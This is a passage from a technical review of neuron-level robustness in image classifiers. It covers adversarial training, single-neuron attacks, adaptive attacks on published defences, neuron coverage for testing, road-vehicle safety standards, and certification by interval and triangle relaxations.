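Zhang and colleagues used their measure to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. They made most of the examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the network's loss by changing the pixels in small steps, keeping each change within a set limit. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Adversarial training raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack from 0.1% to 37.4%.

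Activations changed much less in the adversarially trained network. To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues divided the change in each channel's activations by their size on clean images. In the last convolutional layer, this ratio was 1.88 in the ordinary network and 0.66 in the adversarially trained one. They also found lower sensitivity in adversarially trained versions of Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports that the direction of the change matters too. On adversarial images, it found that adversarial training strengthens the channels that support the right class and suppresses those that count against it.

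The ratio grew from layer to layer and jumped after each ReLU, in one case from 1.54 to 20.59. The jump probably comes from the division, because a ReLU turns many clean activations into 0, which leaves a much smaller number to divide by. Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that ReLUs amplify errors, but a ReLU can't enlarge a change, since its Lipschitz constant is 1.

In the last hidden layer, the neurons whose activations changed most also tended to contribute most to the wrong answer. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Some correlation is expected because Zhang and colleagues calculated a neuron's contribution by multiplying a weight by the activation on the adversarial image, and an attack that raises the activation increases both the change and this product.

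### Stabilising the sensitive neurons

Networks need their sensitive neurons, so removing them is not a simple way to fix a network's weak points. When Zhang and colleagues turned down the most sensitive 10% of neurons in an ordinary VGG-16, its accuracy on clean images collapsed once those neurons were at about 70% of their normal strength. Turning down the same number of other neurons did little harm. Suri and Evans got a similar result when they selected neurons by margin. Removing the 20% of neurons with the smallest margins lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, while removing the nearly half of neurons with the largest margins made almost no difference.

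Zhang and colleagues instead trained the sensitive neurons' activations to change less when the input is perturbed. They added a penalty to adversarial training equal to this change in the most sensitive 10% of neurons in the later layers. For comparison, they also applied the penalty to all neurons and to a random 10%.

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.1% | 37.4% |
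| Penalty on the most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Penalty on all neurons | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Penalty on a random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |

On ImageNet, the penalty on sensitive neurons raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%. These gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues repeated only the version that penalised random neurons, three times. But the comparison with random neurons is useful evidence for premise 4, because it suggests that the gain depends on which neurons are penalised.

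### Attacks aimed at a single neuron

An attacker can use margins to choose a target. Suri and Evans searched for small changes to an image that would produce the same network output as moving one chosen neuron by its margin. They also tried several neurons in turn and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. They tested a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

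| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | 1 neuron | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for large margins | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans say in their abstract that attacks on a single neuron are nearly as effective as attacks on the full model. This is true of the ordinary ImageNet network, but on CIFAR-10 single-neuron attacks succeeded only about a third as often as PGD. The attacks also change the whole image, which alters the activations of many other neurons. Their success shows that a single neuron can be a useful target for an attacker, but not that this neuron alone causes the error.

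Margins helped to predict which neurons made good targets. In the adversarially trained networks, attacks succeeded less often as the margin grew, for about the first 400 of the layer's 512 neurons. The remaining neurons hardly varied between images, so a real input was unlikely to change them by as much as their margins.

Adversarial training affected the two measures differently. It clearly reduced movement in Zhang and colleagues' networks. But when Suri and Evans plotted the margins, scaled for comparison, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks had similar distributions, both with many small margins. Adversarial training therefore seems to work mainly by making neurons harder to move, and much less by reducing the effect of each neuron's movement.

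To enlarge the margins, Suri and Evans added a penalty to ordinary training that limited each neuron's influence on the choice of class. The resulting network, in the last row of the table, withstood PGD about as well as the adversarially trained network did and lost almost no clean accuracy. But an attack that targeted 16 neurons in turn succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for PGD. Since robustness should be judged by the strongest attack, the PGD result substantially overstated how robust this network was.

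### Selectivity, noise and attacks

Inputs can also change by accident, through noise, blur or poor lighting. Ablation experiments had shown that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether selectivity affects robustness to changed inputs. They varied how selective neurons were and found that a network can become more robust to accidental changes but less robust to attacks.

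They used their earlier training method, which rewards or penalises selectivity, and tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Penalising selectivity raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%, and improved it on all 15 kinds. But under PGD and a simpler one-step attack, the less selective networks did worse once the perturbations were large enough.

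Training on perturbed inputs also changed how selective neurons were. Adversarial examples made them more selective, and randomly distorted images made them less selective.

Leavitt and Morcos then measured how strongly each neuron responded to small changes in the input. Neurons in the less selective networks responded more strongly on average, even though these networks coped better with corrupted images. Ranking the networks by their neurons' average sensitivity would therefore have given the wrong order for noise and blur. Responses in the less selective networks were also more uniform across neurons and images, and disturbances spread over more independent directions in the early layers. The researchers suggest that this gives an attacker more to exploit. Random noise may push many neurons in different directions, so its effects partly cancel.

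The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on corruption. Leavitt and Morcos used PGD steps of only 0.0001, so the 40-step attack in their study of activations could move a pixel by at most 0.004 from its starting point, about a sixteenth of the limit they had set. They also tested the networks on adversarial images made for other networks, to check whether selectivity was only making attacks harder to compute. The more selective networks still did better on strongly perturbed images, but attacks made for one network are often weak against another.

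Some methods improve robustness to both random noise and attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training improved resistance to attacks and raised accuracy under the strongest random noise from 39.9% to 79.5%.

### Tracing an error through the network

Sensitivity scores are averages, and an engineer may want to know why one particular image fooled a network. AEVis, a visual tool from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, traces the error through the layers. For each image $x$, it looks for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the network's prediction, by minimising

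$$\big(p(x) - p(x;F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|F_s|,$$

where $p(x)$ is the normal prediction, $p(x;F_s)$ is the prediction using only the channels in the set $F_s$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra channel. Searching every set would take too long, so AEVis gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

The chosen channels and their connections form the image's datapath. Cao and colleagues call the neurons in this datapath critical. Together these neurons are sufficient for a prediction, but removing them may not disable the network, because the rest of it may contain duplicates.

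In the main case study, an expert compared a panda image, an adversarial version of it that a ResNet-101 misclassified as a guenon monkey, and a real guenon image. The adversarial image's datapath began close to the panda's, moved away from it, and merged with the monkey's. Working backwards, the expert found a channel that detected the outline of the panda's ear in the clean image but not in the adversarial one. Later channels also failed to detect the ear. Another channel responded to a spot in the corner of the adversarial image as if it were an eye, and later channels built a monkey's face around it.

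This account of the error is plausible, but the expert did not test it by intervening, for example by restoring the clean activations in the first channel to see whether the network recognised the panda again. He also chose the images himself and belonged to the team that had helped develop the tool. Datapaths are also not unique, because several channels may detect the same thing. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by favouring channels that the compared images share. Even so, over 100 classes, their strict automatic test found the pattern of separating and merging for only about 4% of adversarial images when it compared each with its closest match in the wrong class. An earlier method found it for about 1%.

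### Symptom or cause

Neurons move less in adversarially trained networks, but this does not prove that reduced movement makes a network robust, because movement can change while robustness stays the same. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can make its activations ten times smaller without changing the network's outputs. The neuron's movement and margin both fall to a tenth of their previous values, so it looks less sensitive by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which uses movement, and more sensitive by Suri and Evans's, which uses margin. Only the ratio of movement to margin stays the same.

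Training can exploit such loopholes. When Suri and Evans rewarded large margins directly, networks tended to inflate their scores or shrink their weights, so they used a different penalty. Zhang and colleagues' penalty must have done more than rescale the neurons, because accuracy under attack rose. The early layers were frozen during this training and stayed highly sensitive, so a network can become more robust without becoming less sensitive in every layer.

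A more direct test is to reduce how much neurons' activations move in a trained network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding an operator after each activation function to suppress small deviations from the mean. In leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, this raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. The result supports the view that small movements help cause errors under attack, at least in networks that are already adversarially trained.

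*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies a related idea to networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent. A small disturbance can flip a neuron that is close to its firing threshold, so the training method keeps most neurons away from their thresholds. It adds noise to those that remain close, so that their probability of flipping depends less on small disturbances.

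Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), however, report a contrasting result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their module, A3, reduces each channel's activations by an amount that depends on the input. Adding it made the network more robust, even though it increased the difference between activations on clean and adversarial images. Larger differences do no harm if the correct class still scores highest, so small differences are neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

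### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can also appear to work because it was tested with an unsuitable attack. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so a defence that makes the slope uninformative can stop PGD even though many adversarial examples remain. Researchers therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defence is fully specified, by someone who knows how it works.

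Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to 0. Its designers had claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An attack adapted to this defence reduced the accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

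Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty with six standard attacks. The gains persisted under the two that do not use the network's gradients, which provides some protection against overestimating robustness. But none of the six was designed to defeat the penalty, and a gain of about two points could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

Current evaluations usually include AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks that counts an image as safe only if every attack fails. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard for measuring robustness. When *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, even well-regarded models turned out to be less robust than reported, with one falling from 71.6% to 67.7%.

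Gonçalves and colleagues used AutoAttack to retest two older defences, CAS and CIFS, which identify harmful channels for each image and suppress them. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3, switched off after training | 51.6% | 46.7% |
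| With A3 | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS improved accuracy against PGD but slightly lowered it against AutoAttack. The drop occurred in all 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method that Gonçalves and colleagues tried. *CIFS* (2021) had reported an improvement against AutoAttack, but it used a version with only two of AutoAttack's attacks.

A3 does better, though PGD overstates its benefit: it adds 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Most of the 3.0-point gain remains when A3 is switched off after training, so it probably comes from what the rest of the network learned. Rescaling the channels while the network runs adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which suggests that it mainly hinders PGD. AutoAttack may still overestimate robustness, because it is the same for every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adapting an attack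 to a particular defence can't be automated.

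## Neuron coverage in testing and safety certification

An attack that finds no adversarial example may have left part of the network unexplored. Software testers face the same problem with ordinary programs, so they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepGauge* that a European space standard requires tests to run every statement of the most critical software. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines.

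### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is little use for a network, because the same lines of code process every input. In most of the networks that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested in *DeepXplore*, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold $t$:

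$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ is the set of neurons and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. (The paper prints "for all" instead of "for some", which would count only the neurons that every test activates.)

DeepXplore also generates new tests. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all assign to class $c$. It then picks one network, $j$, and alters the input to increase

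$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between making network $j$ disagree with the others and raising coverage. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way. One driving network turned left correctly on a road image but steered into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

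Neuron coverage treats a neuron that barely passes the threshold the same as one that fires at full strength. Ma and colleagues define finer criteria. One divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Suppose a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 in training and $k = 5$. Tests that produce activations of 1, 1.5, 9 and 12 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. The 12 lies outside the range, so it counts towards neuron boundary coverage instead, which is the share of neurons' upper and lower limits that the tests go beyond. Other criteria count the neurons that are ever among the $k$ most active in their layer, and the different combinations of such neurons.

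### Full coverage with a fault left over

Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron both fire, as they might for a clown. Random tests would probably miss this error, and tests with perfect neuron coverage can miss it too.

In a network with ten neurons, ten tests that each activate a different neuron and leave the other nine off achieve 100% neuron coverage. If neuron 3 detects noses and neuron 7 detects red, no test activates both, so the tests miss a fault that occurs only when both fire. They produce only 10 of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible on-off patterns.

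One remedy is to cover combinations of neurons, which DeepCT does within a layer, according to *Themis* (2024). Ten neurons form 45 pairs with four possible states each, or 180 states in total. The ten tests reach 135 of these (75%) and miss the 45 in which both neurons fire. But one extra test that activates all ten neurons raises this score to 100% too. If the fault occurs only when neurons 3 and 7 fire and neuron 5 does not, all eleven tests still miss it.

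Covering triples would expose that gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly, which is the problem coverage was supposed to avoid. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, pairs have about 2 million states and triples about 1.3 billion. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ruled out this kind of criterion for language models because it takes too much computation. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a different criterion, which requires pairs of test inputs showing that when only one neuron in a layer changes sign, a neuron in the next layer changes sign as a result. This is stricter than neuron coverage, but it still checks neurons two at a time.

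### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage measure can miss some faults and still be useful if tests with higher coverage generally find more faults. Ma and colleagues offered evidence for this. They divided each neuron's range in a small digit-recognition network into 10,000 sections, and found that the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 39.7% of the sections. Adding 10,000 adversarial images raised coverage to as much as 52.3%, and the share of neurons that exceeded their training maximum rose from 13.5% to 27.7%.

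However, the larger set also had twice as many images. If activations were spread evenly over the range, 10,000 random images would reach about 63% of the sections and 20,000 would reach about 86%, whether or not any of them fooled the network. The experiment needed a comparison with 10,000 extra images that the network classified correctly.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, avoided this problem by giving every test suite 100 images. They produced 2,095 suites for eight networks that read digits, classified CIFAR-10 images or steered cars. To vary coverage, they modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewarded more even activations within a layer. They correlated coverage with the attack's success rate, with how natural the images looked, and with how evenly the network's answers were spread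 over the classes. Each comparison produced 64 correlations, and they counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% of the time when its weight was highest. Part of this fall is unsurprising, because an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to fool the network. Still, it shows that pursuing coverage can make errors harder to find. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that coverage is a poor goal by itself, not that it is useless.

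Raising coverage can also make tests less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of them as an 8, the digit whose unaltered images activate the most neurons.

DeepXplore found many errors, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes successes of this kind mainly to the search for adversarial inputs rather than to coverage. That explanation fits DeepXplore's formula, which directly rewards disagreement between networks. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) also cite earlier work in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than a search that simply followed the gradient.

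### Attempts at a better criterion

Some researchers responded by changing what they measure. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) judge tests by the parts of the network that matter most to its decisions. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and others proposed in 2023, drops thresholds. For each layer, it adds up the absolute variances and covariances of the neurons' activations to measure how widely they vary individually and together.

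*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows a basic defect in NLC, that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers therefore ignored any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no full score at which to stop. In every network the paper examined, the last layer accounted for over 89% of the score.

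Kim and colleagues also question the usual way of comparing criteria, which treats adversarial examples as the faults to find. Developers make other mistakes, such as choosing bad training settings, so Kim and colleagues created 101 versions of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberate faults of this kind. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faulty versions, and slightly perturbed images exposed 46, even though the perturbations did not change the original network's answers. The difference is small, but it casts doubt on the assumption by NLC's designers that such perturbed images make a weaker test set.

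Ren and colleagues ran the comparison that the early work lacked, using language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then changed letters or words to make one set that the model still classified correctly and another that it misclassified. In models that generate text one token at a time, adding the first set raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points, and adding the second raised it by 22.1. Over all 33 combinations of criterion and model type, the difference averaged about 0.3 points and was statistically significant in 16. Coverage therefore responds to errors, but nearly all of the increase comes from the texts being new.

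Coverage was a better measure of variety. It rose as expected with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 cases and with the balance between classes in 30. Using it to guide the search for adversarial texts produced only slightly more (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). One reason for the weak results may be that Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. A neuron that outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99 then has an average of 0.1, so the measure could easily miss the one strong activation.

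Activations may be more useful for recognising dangerous inputs than for grading tests. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the number of activated neurons to distinguish ordinary queries from jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### Neuron cover change rate

Pu and colleagues also examined inputs rather than coverage. They noticed that images of the same class activate similar neurons, so a network need not use every neuron on every kind of input. Their neuron cover change rate (NCCR) measures how much a little random noise in the input changes neurons' outputs. Despite its name, it does not measure a change in coverage. According to the abstract, it tracks specifically chosen neurons, but the definition includes every neuron and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

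They compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones on MNIST, and did the same on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks, which got 0% of images right under PGD, had clearly higher change rates than the others. Measuring accuracy on noisy images would have given the same ranking on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it would have wrongly favoured the ordinary network, which scored 93.5% against about 87% for the others. However, the comparison covered only six networks, and rescaling the weights can distort the change rate, as it can Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity score.

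The change rate can also help detect adversarial images, which tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes. Pu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the full list of each image's changes, because clean and adversarial images overlapped when the changes were reduced to a single number. They scored the classifier by the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on PGD examples scored above 0.98 against four of five attacks. It scored 0.90 against the fifth, JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot, while the best rival method scored 0.99. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

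An input with a low change rate can still be unsafe. Pu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with a backdoor, so that it reported one particular sign whenever an image had a white square in the corner. Under weak noise, images with the square had lower change rates than clean images. They had higher rates only when the noise was strong enough to destroy the square.

### Neural criticality and road-vehicle standards

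Car makers have to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe, not just that its tests are varied. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, encourages them to do this component by component. It requires engineers to look for single points of failure, where one hardware fault could cause a hazard, and recommends code coverage as a measure of how thoroughly they have tested each software unit. It is natural to treat neurons as components of this kind.

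*Neural Criticality*, by Diviš and Hrúz, ablates each filter (which produces one channel) of an image classifier in turn and scores the effect on a given image. If the network still chooses the right class, the filter's criticality is the drop in confidence. If the network chooses a wrong class with confidence $q$, the criticality is $1/(1-q)$ when $q$ is below 0.5, and 2 otherwise. A filter therefore scores 0.15 if removing it lowers confidence in the right class from 0.95 to 0.80, and about 1.67 if removing it makes the network choose a wrong class with confidence 0.4.

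Diviš and Hrúz tested four ImageNet classifiers on 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes. MobileNetV2 was less stable than the others because of its projection layers, which compress many channels into a few, much like the down-projections in Qin and colleagues' language models. Diviš and Hrúz suggest protecting critical filters by storing their weights in two places in memory and comparing the copies, or by repeating their computations.

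This analysis could miss serious weaknesses. It used only images that the intact network classified with confidence above 0.8, and a filter that hardly matters for a clear street sign may be essential for one in fog. Removing one filter at a time also can't reveal groups that fail together, such as the four critical units in the small Llama models.

A more basic difficulty is that a car can cause an accident while every neuron works as trained. A camera system may miss a pedestrian in low sun because its training images included few such scenes. ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of.

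ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on both standards. It covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware faults. Developers must set safety requirements for the AI system, control the quality of its data, test it, and monitor it in use. They must also write an assurance argument, which sets out in a structured way how the evidence supports the claim of safety. Criticality scores could support the part of that argument about hardware faults, and coverage could help to show that the tests are varied. Neither is certification in the mathematical sense, which means a proof that covers every input in a stated set.

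## Proving robustness by bounding each neuron

To certify a network at a given image is to prove that it gives the same answer for every image in a stated set around that image. The set usually consists of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some amount ε. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, writes the condition as

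$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} \big(f_c(x') - f_k(x')\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } k \neq c,$$

where $B(x)$ is the set around image $x$, $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, and $c$ is the class it chooses for $x$. Such a proof rules out every attack within the set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't show that $c$ is the right class, and it has no bearing on images outside the set.

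Even an ε of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, allows far too many images to try one at a time. Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, can instead calculate a range of values for each neuron that holds for all of these images. They start with the first layer and end with the class scores.

### Interval bounds

Suppose that each input to a neuron lies somewhere between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The neuron's sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. It is lowest in the opposite case. The two extremes are

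$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{l_i+u_i}{2} + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\,\frac{u_i-l_i}{2}.$$

A ReLU then maps the range $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, which is the next layer's input. This method, interval bound propagation, is very fast because its running time grows only linearly with the number of layers.

A neuron with weights 2 and −3, no bias, and inputs 1 and 0.5 has a sum of 0.5. If each input can change by up to 0.05, the sum stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The neuron is stable, meaning its sum has the same sign for every allowed input. A stable ReLU is linear over these inputs because it either always outputs its sum or always outputs 0. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the sum ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the neuron is unstable because some inputs switch it on and others switch it off.

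The same arithmetic can allow for an internal fault, such as a neuron crashing and outputting 0. Extending that neuron's output range to include 0 makes the bounds on later layers hold whether or not it crashes.

Intervals quickly become too wide because the method treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons both output the brightness of the same pixel, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The next layer starts from this range and widens it further.

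Better methods record each neuron's sum as a formula in the network's inputs, so that the pixel's brightness minus itself cancels to 0 (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*). The formulas are exact as long as every neuron is stable. An unstable neuron has a bend in its graph, which no single linear formula can describe.

### The triangle relaxation

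Verifiers deal with the bend by relaxation, which means replacing the neuron's exact behaviour with a simpler region that contains it. The region is normally convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a ReLU whose sum $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{x+1}{2}.$$

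The two lower limits follow the ReLU, and the upper limit is the straight line from its output at −1 to its output at 1. The triangle is least accurate at $x = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. Interval bounds would allow the whole rectangle from 0 to 1, which has four times the area. For a sum between $l$ and $u$, the upper limit is $u(x-l)/(u-l)$ and the largest error is $-lu/(u-l)$. This error is greatest for neurons whose ranges extend far on both sides of 0.

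Relaxing every ReLU in this way turns the network into a list of linear constraints, and linear programming can find the lowest value of $f_c - f_k$ that they allow. If that value is positive for every rival class $k$, the network is certified at that image. Faster verifiers such as DeepPoly keep only one of the two lower limits for each neuron, so they can substitute the formulas backwards from the output to the input instead of solving a linear program.

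Stable neurons need no relaxation, and Wang and colleagues note that in most networks only a small proportion of neurons are unstable for a given set of inputs. Because each region contains everything the neuron can really do, the method is sound. It may fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies one that isn't robust. (Rounding errors in the computer could break this guarantee, so Wang and colleagues round their bounds outwards.)

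### How the triangle loses precision

A network with one ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. The neuron's sum, $x_1 - x_2$, lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle limits the neuron's output to at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. Adding $x_2$ gives an upper limit of $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$ for the whole network, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Interval bounds give an even looser limit of 2.

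When $x_2$ is 1, the neuron's sum can't be positive, so the neuron outputs 0. The triangle allows 0.5 because it depends only on the sum's overall range, from −1 to 1, and not on the narrower range that remains once $x_2$ is fixed. The neuron's output is at most $1 - x_2$, and adding this constraint lowers the bound to exactly 1.

Computing the maximum with a different ReLU network does not avoid the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds for every rectangular set of inputs. Yet the exact bounds are easy to find by other means, because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so its smallest and largest values are at two corners of the rectangle.

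### The single-neuron barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, all of which relax each neuron separately, cannot give a tighter bound than a linear program with the best possible relaxation of every neuron. For ReLUs, that relaxation is the triangle. Many of these verifiers had seemed to be quite different methods. Their shared limit is called the single-neuron convex barrier.

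The barrier would hardly matter if the best relaxation were nearly exact in practice. To test whether it is, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for every neuron in a network, for each image. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table compares results for a small network with those from an exact solver limited to one hour. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was tested on MNIST digits. The figures are percentages of digits that the network gets wrong, either unchanged or after a change of at most ε per pixel.

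| Training | ε | Errors the solver found | Most errors possible, by the solver | Most errors possible, by the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
| For certifiability | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

For the adversarially trained network, the solver ran out of time on many digits, so the true share of digits that are not robust is between 16.3% and 34.4%. The triangle left 61.6% of digits uncertified, so at least 27% of all the digits were robust but could not be certified with it. A single-neuron method that needs much less computation left 71.3% uncertified, so the years of extra computing closed only a small part of the gap.

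Salman and colleagues also measured the largest ε that each method could certify. On ten MNIST digits, the PGD attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones to fool ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Part of this gap may come from PGD missing some adversarial examples, but the comparison with the exact solver shows that the triangle also contributes to it.

They give three reasons why the bounds are loose. The method computes each neuron's range without considering the other neurons in its layer, loose ranges in early layers make later ranges looser, and every unstable ReLU adds further error.

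### Bounding several neurons together

One way past the barrier, used in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), is to still relax one neuron at a time, but over all of its inputs instead of only their sum. In the example of the maximum, this adds the missing constraint, because the smallest convex region for the neuron's output over both inputs has $1 - x_2$ as one of its limits.

The more common approach is to relax several neurons jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a method of this kind called k-ReLU, where $k$ is the number of neurons in each group. Their example has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1. One neuron receives the sum $s = a + b$ and another receives $t = a - b$, and the task is to prove that

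$$\text{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t) \le 4.$$

Both $s$ and $t$ range from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow outputs of up to $1 + s/2$ and $1 + t/2$. The total is then at most $3 + s/2 + t$, which equals $3 + 1.5a - 0.5b$. This bound reaches 5 when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the proof fails.

However, $s$ and $t$ can't both be large, because they add up to $2a$, which is at most 2. Treating the neurons as a pair gives the further constraint

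$$2\,\text{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t) \le s + t + 2.$$

The two outputs therefore sum to at most $1 + a$, or 2. The expression to bound contains another $\text{ReLU}(t)$, which is also at most 2, so the total is at most 4.

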